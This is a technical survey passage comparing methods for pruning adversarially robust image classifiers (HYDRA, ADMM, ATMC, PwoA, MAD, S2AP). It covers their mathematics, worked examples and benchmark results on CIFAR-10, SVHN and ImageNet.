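Earlier work on ordinary training had found that a small network trained from scratch does as well as one of the same shape made by training a large network and then removing filters. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, tested whether this is also true of adversarial training.

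Very small networks can fail to learn when trained adversarially from scratch. The smallest MNIST classifier tested by Ye and colleagues has two convolutional layers, with two and four filters. Trained this way, it reached 11.35% accuracy with or without an attack, which is what a network scores by answering "1" every time. They tried seven ways of setting the initial weights with each of three optimisers, using ten random seeds per combination. Only two of the 21 combinations did better, and the best averaged 70.47% robust accuracy. Small networks that inherited their initial weights from a larger one often failed too, which led Ye and colleagues to doubt that the lottery ticket hypothesis carries over to adversarial training. But when they trained a network four times as wide and removed filters until it had the same shape as the small classifier, it reached 96.22% clean and 89.41% robust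 accuracy.

The small network can therefore represent a robust classifier, but adversarial training from scratch rarely finds one. For this architecture at least, small networks fail because training goes wrong, not because they lack capacity.

Pruning has a much smaller advantage when the small network can be trained from scratch at all. For a ResNet-18 with one sixteenth of the usual filters, Ye and colleagues report 34.40% robust accuracy when training from scratch and 37.90% when pruning a network twice as wide. At half the usual width, robust accuracy is 47.28% from scratch and 48.00% after pruning the full network. Too little training is unlikely to explain the difference, since they trained the CIFAR-10 baselines for 300 epochs and doubled the training time if the loss was still falling.

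The HYDRA experiments make the same comparison for individual weights, using VGG16 on CIFAR-10. They use a stronger attack, with 50 PGD steps and ten random restarts. The dense network has 82.7% clean accuracy and 51.9% robust accuracy.

| Sparsity | From scratch, clean | From scratch, robust | Magnitude pruning, clean | Magnitude pruning, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7% | 45.6% | 78.8% | 47.7% |
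| 95% | 71.5% | 42.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% |
| 99% | 34.4% | 24.6% | 63.2% | 34.1% |

Magnitude pruning gives higher robust accuracy than training from scratch at every sparsity, by about two points at 90% and 9.5 points at 99%. Someone who can't train the large network loses little robustness by training from scratch at 90% sparsity, though they also lose four points of clean accuracy. At 99%, training from scratch is a poor choice, and magnitude pruning isn't good either, since it loses 17.8 points compared with the dense network.

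### Whether to start from a wider network

Wider networks lose less robustness at the same sparsity. Sehwag and colleagues report that with 90% of the weights removed, WRN-28-10 lost only 0.3 points of robust accuracy, while the narrower WRN-28-4 lost 1.4. Their main results imply a loss of 2.0 points for WRN-28-4, which is still more than the wider network lost. They appear to have chosen which weights to remove using HYDRA's learned scores. With magnitude pruning, WRN-28-4 lost 3.4 points.

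Networks with the same sparsity can differ in size, however. WRN-28-10 has about 36 million weights and WRN-28-4 about 6 million, so at 90% sparsity the wider network still has six times as many. Someone with a fixed memory limit needs to know whether a wider starting network gives a better result at the same final size.

Experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that pruning from a wider network sometimes improves robustness. They pruned ResNet-18 to one sixteenth of its full width, starting from networks two, four, eight and sixteen times as wide as the target. Robust accuracy was between 37.78% and 38.01% in every case, so the extra width didn't help. When the target was a quarter of the full width, starting from the full network gave 47.19% and starting from half width gave 45.49%. On MNIST, the widest starting network gave a worse result for the smallest target, 87.79% robust accuracy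 compared with 92.16% from a network half as wide. A very wide network seems to be worth training only if the final network is large enough to benefit.

### Pruning with ADMM

Magnitude pruning chooses weights to remove without checking how their removal affects the loss. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) lets training and pruning influence each other. It is a general method for solving hard problems that can be split into two easier parts. Here, the problem is to minimise the adversarial loss while keeping at most k weights.

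ADMM works with two copies of the weights. The first, θ, is free to take any values, and adversarial training adjusts it in the usual way. The second, z, may have at most k non-zero entries. A penalty pulls the copies together, and a third list of numbers, the dual variable u, adds up their past disagreements. The method repeats three updates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - z + u\|_2^2$$

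$$z \leftarrow \Pi_{k}(\theta + u)$$

$$u \leftarrow u + \theta - z$$

L_adv is the worst-case loss of adversarial training, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the first update is a step of adversarial training with the penalty added. The second projects θ + u onto the closest list with at most k non-zero entries, by keeping the k largest entries by absolute value and setting the others to zero.

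Take four weights, of which we may keep two, and start with u at zero.

| Round | θ after training | θ + u | z after projection | u after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, −0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.4, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.9, −0.45, 0.35, 0.02) | (0.9, −0.45, 0.75, 0.12) | (0.9, 0, 0.75, 0) | (0, −0.45, 0, 0.12) |

In the first round, the projection keeps the two largest weights, as magnitude pruning would. The penalty then pulls θ towards z − u, which is (0.9, −0.5, −0.4, −0.1), so it pushes the third and fourth weights down. The fourth falls nearly to zero because the network works without it. The third falls only to 0.35 because reducing it further would raise the adversarial loss too much. Adding u brings the third entry to 0.75, so the second projection drops the second weight and keeps the third, which magnitude pruning would have removed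 permanently.

ADMM still selects weights by size, but it uses the size of θ + u, which reflects how strongly training has kept each weight away from zero over many rounds. The projection is exact, but the training step is approximate, and because the loss is not convex, the method is not guaranteed to find the best mask. Once θ and z are close enough, the procedure removes the weights that are zero in z and fine-tunes the rest.

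Ye and colleagues were among the first to combine ADMM with adversarial training. They prune every layer by the same proportion. To remove whole filters, they change only the projection, which then keeps the filters with the largest sums of squared entries. The last update in their paper multiplies θ − z by ρ, which belongs to a different scaling of u and doesn't match the other two updates. If someone reimplemented the method as printed, with ρ = 0.001, u would grow a thousand times more slowly than it should.

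ADMM improved on magnitude pruning followed by retraining mainly when the cut was large. When a full ResNet-18 was reduced to one sixteenth of its width, ADMM gave 64.17% clean and 37.99% robust accuracy, while the simpler method gave 60.26% and 36.18%. When the starting network was only twice as wide as the target, the two methods were usually within about a point of each other. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the simpler method failed completely at high sparsity, but ADMM did not.

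In the HYDRA experiments, ADMM and magnitude pruning both leave VGG16 with 34.1% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity, but these results can't be compared directly because the two methods started from different dense networks. The network used for ADMM had 44.2% robust accuracy, while the one used for magnitude pruning had 51.9% and had trained on 500,000 extra images. ADMM therefore lost 10.1 points of robust accuracy and magnitude pruning lost 17.8, though ADMM lost more clean accuracy (24.2 points, compared with 19.5). Sehwag and colleagues did start ADMM and HYDRA from the same network, and HYDRA was 3.8 points more robust at 99% sparsity. ADMM also failed to train MobileNet-v2, a network designed to be compact, at that sparsity.

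### Adding factorisation and quantization

Pruning is one of several ways to make a network smaller. Factorisation replaces a large weight matrix with a product of simpler ones, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, combine all three with adversarial training in a method called ATMC. They write each layer's weight matrix W as

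$$W = UV + C$$

and limit the total number of non-zero entries in U, V and C across the whole network. Factorisation can save a lot when a matrix has a regular pattern. A 100 by 100 matrix in which every entry is the same has 10,000 non-zero entries, but it is the product of one column and one row with 100 entries each. C handles the exceptions that don't fit the pattern. If U and V contribute nothing useful, the method can put all its non-zero entries in C, which amounts to ordinary pruning.

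For quantization, ATMC allows each of the three matrices at most 2ᵇ different non-zero values, where b is the number of bits per entry, and learns these values during training. After each adversarial training step, it keeps only the largest entries to meet the sparsity limit. It then makes a second copy of the weights, groups similar values, and replaces each group with its average, reserving one group for zero. ATMC uses ADMM to link the two copies and so combine sparsity with quantization, whereas Ye and colleagues use it to combine sparsity with training.

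Gui and colleagues ran most of their CIFAR-10 experiments at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but they also report results at 8/255 for a ResNet-34 with 21 million weights. At 99.5% sparsity, about 105,000 of those weights remain. One of their baselines, ℓ0 pruning, also starts from a dense robust network but applies the sparsity limit during adversarial training, without factorisation or quantisation.

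| Method | Clean, 99.5% sparsity | Robust, 99.5% sparsity | Clean, 99.9% sparsity | Robust, 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning, then adversarial fine-tuning | 72.96% | 45.69% | 55.10% | 33.98% |
| ℓ0 pruning during adversarial training | 75.63% | 48.13% | 55.64% | 35.32% |
| ATMC, 32 bits | 75.69% | 48.75% | 56.78% | 36.08% |
| ATMC, 8 bits | 74.86% | 48.10% | 55.88% | 35.29% |

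At 99.5% sparsity, most of ATMC's advantage over magnitude pruning comes from training under the sparsity limit, which adds 2.4 points of robust accuracy. Factorisation adds another 0.6. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 32 lowers robust accuracy by about 0.7 points but cuts their storage to a quarter, which is the best trade-off of the three.

These ResNet-34 figures look much better than the 34.1% for magnitude pruning on VGG16 at a lower sparsity, but the architectures differ and the attack was weaker. Gui and colleagues used seven PGD steps, while the HYDRA experiments used 50 steps and ten restarts, so the ResNet-34 figures are probably somewhat too high. The HYDRA baseline also prunes layer by layer, while ATMC prunes globally, as do layer-adaptive rules such as LAMP.

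### Pruning without adversarial examples

All the successful methods so far generate adversarial examples throughout pruning and fine-tuning, which accounts for most of their computation. PwoA, a method introduced by Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, avoids this. It is meant for someone who downloads a robust network that others trained at great expense and wants to shrink it on a modest budget.

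PwoA uses distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is the dense robust network and the student is the same network during pruning. On unaltered training images, the student minimises

$$\lambda D + \lambda_x \sum_{l} \mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_l) - \lambda_y \sum_{l} \mathrm{HSIC}(Y, Z_l)$$

D measures the gap between the two networks' class probabilities after making them less extreme. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, including non-linearly. X is the image, Y its label and Zₗ the output of layer l. The second term penalizes each layer for passing on details of the image, which an attacker could alter, and the third rewards it for keeping information about the label. PwoA enforces the sparsity limit with the same ADMM updates as before, but with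 this objective in place of the adversarial loss.

The objective leaves out the usual classification loss, which trains the network directly on the true labels. When Jian and colleagues added this loss with a weight of 1 while pruning a CIFAR-100 network to 75% sparsity, clean accuracy rose from 60.92% to 78.66%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 26.44% to 0.08%. Training on the true labels teaches the network to use any feature that helps on unaltered images, including features that an attacker can easily change, which is also why ordinary fine-tuning harmed robust networks. The teacher's outputs reflect only the features that a robust network has learned to use.

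Distillation accounts for most of the robustness that the method preserves. On CIFAR-10, a WRN-34-10 had 52.61% accuracy under AutoAttack before pruning. At 75% sparsity, distillation alone preserved 48.26%, and adding the HSIC terms raised this to 49.03%. At 93.75% sparsity, the full method reached 43.33%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 88.5% throughout, slightly above that of the dense network.

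HYDRA and the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues needed four to seven times as much training time as PwoA to match its robustness at 75% sparsity, and on CIFAR-100 they never matched it. The comparison favors PwoA a little because it leaves out the time spent training the teacher, which is fair only if someone else has already trained it. HYDRA also used the TRADES loss on networks trained with a different method, and Jian and colleagues acknowledge that this hurt its results. The time saved also depends on the number of epochs. PwoA took less than a third of the estimated time per epoch of an older distillation method that, unlike PwoA, uses adversarial examples, but it needed 150 epochs instead of 60, so the total fell only from 2.46 to 1.88 hours.

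Adversarial examples can still improve PwoA's results when there is time to use them. Replacing 20% of the training images with adversarial examples raised AutoAttack accuracy at 93.75% sparsity from 43.33% to 48.44%. The run took about 17 hours on one graphics processor.

The main experiments of Jian and colleagues stop at 93.75% sparsity, and PwoA does badly beyond that. In the benchmark of Piras and colleagues, a ResNet-18 pruned with PwoA falls from 45.35% accuracy under AutoAttack at 90% sparsity to 28.95% at 99%. A likely reason is that the student is trained to match its teacher only on unaltered images. At moderate sparsity, it keeps enough of the teacher's weights to behave similarly on the altered images nearby. At 99%, training has to reach a substantially different solution without using any adversarial examples. PwoA can therefore prune a robust network by a factor of about ten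 with little compute, but pruning much further requires adversarial examples.

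## Learning which weights to keep: HYDRA and later score-based methods

Magnitude pruning, ADMM and PwoA all end by keeping the largest weights, although ADMM and PwoA first shrink unneeded weights during training. HYDRA, by Sehwag and colleagues, ranks the weights by separate importance scores, which it adjusts by gradient descent on the robust loss. The weights stay frozen while the scores change, so HYDRA searches for the most robust subnetwork of a pretrained network.

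### Replacing the mask with scores

Gradient descent can't adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, but scores can take any value. Let M(s, k) be the mask with a one for each of the k weights whose scores are largest in absolute value, and a zero for every other weight. HYDRA then looks for the scores that solve

$$\min_{s} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot M(s,k), x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

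The limit on the number of weights needs no separate constraint here, because M always keeps exactly k of them.

The true gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere. A small change to one score usually leaves the ranking as it was, so neither the mask nor the loss changes. If the change swaps a kept weight with a pruned one, the loss jumps.

HYDRA gets round this with the straight-through estimator, which Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) had used to find accurate subnetworks in networks with random weights. The forward pass uses the real mask, so only the top k weights take part. The backward pass treats each mask entry as if it were equal to the size of its score, which makes the derivative one instead of zero. For a positive score, the chain rule then gives

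$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \approx g_i \theta_i$$

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the masked weight θᵢmᵢ. (For a negative score, the sign flips.) Removed weights have such a gradient too. It depends on the activation at the start of the missing connection and the error signal at its end, and the network computes both anyway.

Restoring a removed weight moves θᵢmᵢ from zero to θᵢ, which changes the loss by roughly gᵢθᵢ. If this product is negative, restoring the weight would lower the loss, so gradient descent raises its score; if it is positive, the score falls. The k weights to keep are chosen again from all the weights at every update, so a weight removed early can return, unlike in the 40-step magnitude pruning described earlier.

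The estimate is a linear approximation made one weight at a time, so it misses cases where either of two weights can be removed but not both. Later updates can correct this mistake because each gradient comes from the network as currently masked. Once one of the two weights is removed, the other's gradient reflects its absence.

### The five steps

1. Train the dense network adversarially.
2. Give each weight a starting score in proportion to its value.
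3. Freeze the weights and lower the robust loss by adjusting the scores, generating fresh adversarial examples against the masked network for each batch.
4. Fix the mask by keeping the weights with the largest scores in absolute value.
5. Fine-tune the remaining weights adversarially, starting from their values in the dense network.

For layer l, the starting scores in the second step are

$$s_l^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}_l}} \cdot \frac{\theta_l}{\max |\theta_l|}$$

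The fan-in is the number of inputs to each unit. A convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters and 64 input channels has a fan-in of 576, so its scores start between −0.102 and 0.102. Sehwag and colleagues keep the same share of weights in every layer, mainly so that most of the pruned weights don't come from the large fully connected layers.

The third step can use other losses. Sehwag and colleagues also use losses that lead to certified robustness, and they find robust subnetworks inside networks that had only ordinary training.

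This example follows one update to four made-up weights. Their layer has a fan-in of 6, so the square root equals 1. The method may keep two of the four weights, and the step size is 0.5.

| Weight θ | Starting score | Kept at first | Gradient g | gθ | New score | Kept after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | yes | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.48 | no |
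| 0.2 | 0.25 | no | −3 | −0.6 | 0.55 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | no | 1 | 0.1 | 0.075 | no |

The third weight is half the size of the second, but restoring it would lower the loss by about 0.6, so its score more than doubles and it takes the second weight's place. None of the weights has changed. On this batch, the network would apparently also do better without the largest weight, but that weight's initial score was so high that one update isn't enough to remove it. It would be pruned only if later batches also lowered its score.

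### Why the starting scores matter

HYDRA's initial scores rank the weights in each layer by absolute value, so it starts from the same mask that magnitude pruning would produce. All of its gains over magnitude pruning come from later swaps between kept and pruned weights as the scores change.

Sehwag and colleagues compared this initialization with four common ways of initializing the scores randomly. They used the same network, a dense VGG16 with 51.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the same attack as in their comparison with training from scratch.

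| Method | Robust, 90% sparsity | Robust, 95% sparsity | Robust, 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 47.7% | 45.2% | 34.1% |
| Learned scores, random start | 44.8–45.2% | 42.1–42.5% | 36.4–36.8% |
| Learned scores, scaled start (HYDRA) | 49.5% | 48.7% | 41.7% |

With a random start, learned scores are worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity. At 99% sparsity, they are better by about 2.5 points, and the scaled start adds another five points. Clean accuracy at 99% sparsity follows the same order, with 63.2% for magnitude pruning, about 66% for random starts and 73.2% for the scaled start.

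Sehwag and colleagues found that gradients were much larger throughout the search when it began from the scaled scores. A likely reason is that a random 1% of a trained network's weights passes on very little of the signal, so the error that reaches most connections is a poor guide to which of them would help. The largest 1% still preserves some of the original network's function.

The square root in the formula affects how easily weights enter and leave the mask, but not which weights start in it, since it multiplies every score in a layer by the same number. The mask depends only on the order of the scores, so making a layer's scores ten times larger has the same effect as making its learning rate ten times smaller (ignoring any penalty on the size of the scores). At 99% sparsity and before fine-tuning, VGG16 had 31.6% robust accuracy without the factor and 35.8% with it. Replacing the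 6 with other even numbers from 2 to 14 gave between 33.2% and 35.7%, so the exact value isn't critical.

The 35.8% accuracy comes from a subnetwork whose weights have not changed since the dense network was trained, yet it is slightly higher than what magnitude pruning reaches after fine-tuning.

### What HYDRA gains over magnitude pruning

The advantage grows with sparsity on the two architectures that Sehwag and colleagues tested most. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, with the ten digits as classes.

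| Network and data | Dense | Magnitude, 90% | HYDRA, 90% | Magnitude, 95% | HYDRA, 95% | Magnitude, 99% | HYDRA, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 47.7% | 49.5% | 45.2% | 48.7% | 34.1% | 41.7% |
| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.2% | 48.8% | 54.2% | 36.1% | 47.3% |
| VGG16, SVHN | 53.5% | 51.5% | 52.4% | 50.4% | 51.7% | 29.0% | 46.8% |
| WRN-28-4, SVHN | 60.1% | 59.4% | 62.8% | 53.4% | 59.8% | 45.3% | 52.4% |

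On CIFAR-10, learning scores instead of pruning by magnitude raises robust accuracy by less than two points when 90% of the weights are removed. When 99% are removed, the gain is 7.6 points on VGG16 and 11.2 on WRN-28-4. HYDRA usually improves clean accuracy as well. The main exception is WRN-28-4 on SVHN with 99% of the weights removed, where clean accuracy is 82.2% with HYDRA and 82.8% with magnitude pruning.

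Robustness still falls substantially at 99% sparsity. Even with learned scores, VGG16 loses ten points on CIFAR-10, and the losses are proportionally larger on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is 4/255. A dense ResNet-50 has 60.2% clean and 32.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet. At 95% sparsity, HYDRA gives 47.1% clean and 21.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.0% and 19.6% for magnitude pruning. At 99%, HYDRA gives 31.5% and 13.0%, and magnitude pruning gives 24.8% and 9.8%.

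The magnitude baseline in these experiments prunes the network in a single step, although gradual pruning can avoid some mistakes. On ImageNet, Sehwag and colleagues also ran magnitude pruning in 20 steps. This raised robust accuracy by 0.3 points at 95% sparsity but lowered it by 1.4 points at 99%, so gradual pruning does not close the gap.

Gradient masking does not seem to explain the results either. AutoAttack lowers the measured robust accuracy of the dense VGG16 from 51.9% to 48.3%, and that of the VGG16 with 95% of its weights pruned from 48.7% to 44.8%. Running PGD with 100 restarts instead of ten lowers both networks' accuracy by less than a point. If pruning had merely hidden the gradients, the stronger attacks should have hurt the pruned network much more than the dense one.

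Learned scores also help ordinary networks. With ordinary training throughout, a VGG16 at 99% sparsity has 90.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with HYDRA and 86.1% with magnitude pruning. So part of HYDRA's advantage on robust networks probably comes from learning a mask, regardless of the loss. One could measure the robust loss's contribution by learning one mask with the ordinary loss and another with the robust loss, then fine-tuning both networks adversarially.

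### Data, epochs and cost

Finding a good mask takes a lot of data but little training. Sehwag and colleagues varied the number of images used in the third step for VGG16 at 99% sparsity. With few images, the method hardly improved on magnitude pruning. The gains began at around 5,000 images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, and kept growing with more images. With millions of weights to choose from, the method can probably find a mask that fits a few hundred images but works poorly on others.

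They also varied the length of the search from one epoch to 100. Five epochs were enough for a large gain, and further epochs helped less and less. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they settled on 20 epochs of search, with 100 for training the dense network and 100 for fine-tuning. The whole procedure therefore takes 220 epochs, 10% more than the 200 for magnitude pruning. If the dense network is already trained, the remaining steps take 120 epochs instead of 100. On ImageNet, the search took 90 epochs, as many as training the dense network, so it increased the total training time by far more than 10%.

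ADMM takes longer than HYDRA on CIFAR-10 because its pruning stage lasts 100 epochs. On VGG16, HYDRA's lead over ADMM in robust accuracy is 3.8 points at 99% sparsity, 1.1 at 95% and 0.7 at 90%. Sehwag and colleagues also compared the two methods on other architectures at 99% sparsity.

| Network | ADMM, clean | ADMM, robust | HYDRA, clean | HYDRA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.7% | 36.1% | 69.0% | 41.6% |
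| ResNet-34 | 68.8% | 41.5% | 71.8% | 44.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.1% | 42.2% | 73.9% | 45.3% |
| WRN-28-2 | 48.3% | 30.9% | 54.2% | 34.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 53.4% | 33.8% | 66.7% | 40.1% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 39.7% | 26.4% |

HYDRA has higher robust accuracy than ADMM on all six networks, by about three points on the larger ResNets and more than five on ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet. On MobileNet-v2, HYDRA produces a working but poor classifier, while ADMM does no better than guessing.

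### MAD: scoring weights by sensitivity

HYDRA's gradient treats the effect of each weight as linear. Lee, Kim and Ro (2022), in *Masking Adversarial Damage*, also use the curvature of the loss, which lets them account for how weights interact. Their method, MAD, adapts Optimal Brain Damage, an idea from around 1990.

At the end of ordinary training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is close to zero. If we then change the weights by Δ, the main remaining term in the change of the loss is

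$$\frac{1}{2} \Delta^{\top} H \Delta$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its diagonal entries describe how sharply the loss curves when one weight changes, and its other entries describe how pairs of weights interact. Optimal Brain Damage ignores the interactions. Removing weight i changes it by −θᵢ, so the method estimates the damage as ½θᵢ²Hᵢᵢ and removes the weights with the lowest estimates. A small weight can score highly if the loss curves sharply in its direction.

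Lee and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails for adversarial examples. Even a robust network gets about half of them wrong, so its loss on them is high and the gradient isn't close to zero. MAD therefore looks for nearby weights at which the gradient is close to zero. For each adversarial example, it multiplies the weights by a temporary mask with values between zero and one, and adjusts the mask for 20 steps so that the network classifies that example well. If m* is the resulting mask, moving from the masked weights back to the original ones changes them by Δ = θ ⊙ (1 − m*). The formula above then estimates how much this change raises the loss, a quantity Lee and colleagues call adversarial saliency. The gradient at the masked weights is only roughly zero, since 20 steps may not reach a minimum and the mask values must stay between zero and one.

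The full Hessian of VGG16, with 14.7 million weights, would have about 200 trillion entries. MAD approximates it one layer at a time by a method called K-FAC, which builds the curvature from two much smaller tables. Z describes the loss gradients at the layer's output channels, and A describes which of the layer's inputs tend to be active together. MAD also sets every entry of Z off the diagonal to zero. For the weight that connects input j to output channel i, the saliency is then

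$$\frac{Z_{ii}}{2} \, \Delta_{ij} \sum_{k} A_{jk} \Delta_{ik}$$

The sum covers all the weights that feed the same channel, so each weight's score depends on what happens to the others. It leaves out interactions between channels or layers. A mask fitted to one adversarial example doesn't suit others, so MAD averages the saliency over the training images and removes the weights with the lowest average. It then trains the sparse network adversarially for 60 epochs, starting at a high learning rate.

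Oddly, MAD can remove a weight that the network kept intact while resisting an attack and keep one that was much reduced. Suppose two weights of 0.5 feed the same channel through unrelated inputs, and the curvature is 4 for both. If the temporary mask leaves the first weight unchanged (a value of 1) and cuts the second to a fifth (0.2), their saliencies are 0 and ½ × 4 × 0.4² = 0.32, so MAD removes the first and keeps the second. Lee and colleagues interpret high saliency as sensitivity. In their view, small changes to such a weight easily flip predictions on adversarial examples, so adversarial training can use it to build robustness. That makes sense only if the training after pruning corrects the weights that MAD keeps, which the high learning rate allows.

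They test the ranking by reversing it. The table shows VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Weights removed | Clean, 90% sparsity | Robust, 90% sparsity | Clean, 99% sparsity | Robust, 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest saliency first (MAD) | 81.4% | 45.1% | 61.5% | 35.0% |
| Random | 70.5% | 39.7% | 46.3% | 28.4% |
| Highest saliency first | 69.6% | 38.7% | 53.2% | 30.1% |

Removing the least salient weights clearly works best. Removing the most salient weights is one point worse than removing random ones at 90% sparsity and 1.7 points better at 99%. It should be far worse if saliency measured importance across its whole range, so most of the useful information seems to be at the low end of the ranking.

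Lee and colleagues find that MAD beats the older methods by a modest margin at 90% sparsity. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 45.1% with VGG16 (43.5% for HYDRA), 48.2% with ResNet-18 (47.6%) and 51.5% with WRN-28-10 (50.8%). On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it gains between 0.9 and 2.7 points over HYDRA. They also find that saliency peaks in the first layers of VGG16, so a method that removes the same share of weights from every layer may cut too much there.

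### An independent comparison

Piras and colleagues retrained these methods for their benchmark and could not reproduce MAD's published results on CIFAR-10. Their accuracies were about five points lower, and they invited others to submit better networks. They also trained HYDRA without the 500,000 extra images used in its original training. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
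|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| ResNet-18, ADMM | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| ResNet-18, MAD | 43.50% | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 42.78% | 43.81% | 42.61% | 35.56% |
| VGG16, ADMM | 41.59% | 39.92% | 38.44% | 31.30% |
| VGG16, MAD | 40.30% | 39.80% | 38.10% | 25.90% |

HYDRA beats MAD in every comparison, but MAD started from less robust dense networks. At 90% sparsity, MAD loses less robustness on ResNet-18 than HYDRA does. At 99%, the starting point no longer explains the gap, because MAD loses about 14 points on each network while HYDRA loses seven or eight. Magnitude pruning also beats MAD on both networks at that sparsity, reaching 30.04% on ResNet-18 and 27.52% on VGG16. On SVHN, MAD often failed to train, and Piras and colleagues had to change its training procedure to get any results. Their version may understate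 how well the method can perform, but getting MAD to work will probably take time.

HYDRA's lead over ADMM also looks less secure here than in its own paper. On VGG16, HYDRA still leads by about four points. On ResNet-18, ADMM is slightly ahead at 90% and 95% sparsity, even though it started from a network that was 2.5 points less robust. At 99%, HYDRA leads by only 1.6 points, compared with 5.5 in the original experiments. HYDRA's advantage over magnitude pruning holds up much better. At 99% sparsity, it is about eight points on VGG16 and nearly nine on ResNet-18.

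### Why small changes in the scores can matter

HYDRA's mask depends only on the order of the scores, so a tiny change in the scores can add or remove weights near the cutoff. In the worked update, the second and third weights ended with scores of 0.48 and 0.55. Moving each score more than 0.035 toward the other would swap their order. In a layer with a million weights, many scores lie much closer to the cutoff than that. If the loss rises steeply when the scores move a little, the final mask may have a low loss only because of chance in the last few updates.

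Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to find scores that still work after such changes. They borrow from adversarial weight perturbation, a training method by Wu and colleagues (2020) that makes networks more robust by training them to withstand small harmful changes to their own weights. S2AP applies the idea to the scores:

$$\min_{s} \; \max_{z} \; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta \odot M(s+z, k)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z_l\| \le \gamma \|s_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

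Here z is a perturbation of the scores, and L_adv is again the robust loss. The limit applies to each layer separately because scores differ in scale between layers, so a change that is negligible in one layer could be large in another. The value of γ is between 0.001 and 0.0075, depending on the network and data. Swapping the two weights in the worked example would take a γ of about 0.046, so S2AP can only swap weights whose scores are much closer together.

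S2AP runs ordinary score learning for five epochs, then does the following for each batch during the remaining 15:

1. Generate adversarial examples against the current masked network.
2. Take one gradient step on z in the direction that raises the robust loss.
3. Shrink z in any layer where it exceeds the limit.
4. Add z to the scores, compute the gradient there, and use it to update the scores.
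5. Subtract z again, and save the scores if their loss is the lowest so far.

The printed pseudocode leaves out the addition in the fourth step but keeps the subtraction in the fifth, so implementing it as printed would shift the scores by −z after every batch.

Fine-tuning uses the same idea on the weights that remain. With the mask m* fixed, S2AP looks for weights that keep the robust loss low under the worst small perturbation ν:

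$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\nu} \; L_{\text{adv}}((\theta + \nu) \odot m^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\nu_l\| \le \gamma \|\theta_l\| \text{ for every layer } l$$

### What S2AP gains and where it loses

S2AP can be added to any method that learns scores. Piras and colleagues tested it mainly on HYDRA and on HARP, a successor that also learns how much to remove from each layer. They also ran a small trial on a vision transformer. The table shows HYDRA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with and without S2AP.

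| Network | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 47.55% | 46.76% | 42.95% | 36.10% |
| ResNet-18, with S2AP | 48.30% | 47.27% | 44.21% | 37.24% |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 44.63% | 43.07% | 40.75% | 33.24% |
| VGG16, with S2AP | 44.95% | 43.57% | 41.48% | 34.09% |
| WRN-28-4, HYDRA | 50.17% | 50.17% | 49.22% | 42.28% |
| WRN-28-4, with S2AP | 50.79% | 50.40% | 49.40% | 42.01% |

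The largest gain on CIFAR-10 in Piras and colleagues' results is 1.31 points, for HARP on WRN-28-4, although they describe the gains as up to two points. The average over both methods is about 0.7. Many of the differences are smaller than the reported variation between runs. For ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity, for example, the figures are 42.95 ± 1.38 and 44.21 ± 0.92. But S2AP scores higher in 23 of the 24 comparisons, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

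However, the comparison favours S2AP in two ways. Piras and colleagues tried six values of γ and chose the one that gave the highest robust accuracy, while the original methods had no equivalent setting to tune. S2AP also perturbs the weights during fine-tuning, which is known to improve robustness even without pruning. A fairer baseline would be HYDRA's own mask, fine-tuned with the same weight perturbations.

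Comparing the masks before fine-tuning avoids the second problem. S2AP does better in 21 of the 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10, and some of its gains at high sparsity are large. For VGG16 at 99% sparsity, robust accuracy rises from 20.54% to 29.67% with HYDRA and from 24.22% to 36.41% with HARP. So the score perturbations find better masks, but after fine-tuning, these gains of nine and twelve points shrink to less than one. Adversarial fine-tuning can make up for most of the accuracy lost to a worse mask, which limits how much a better mask can help someone who fine-tunes anyway.

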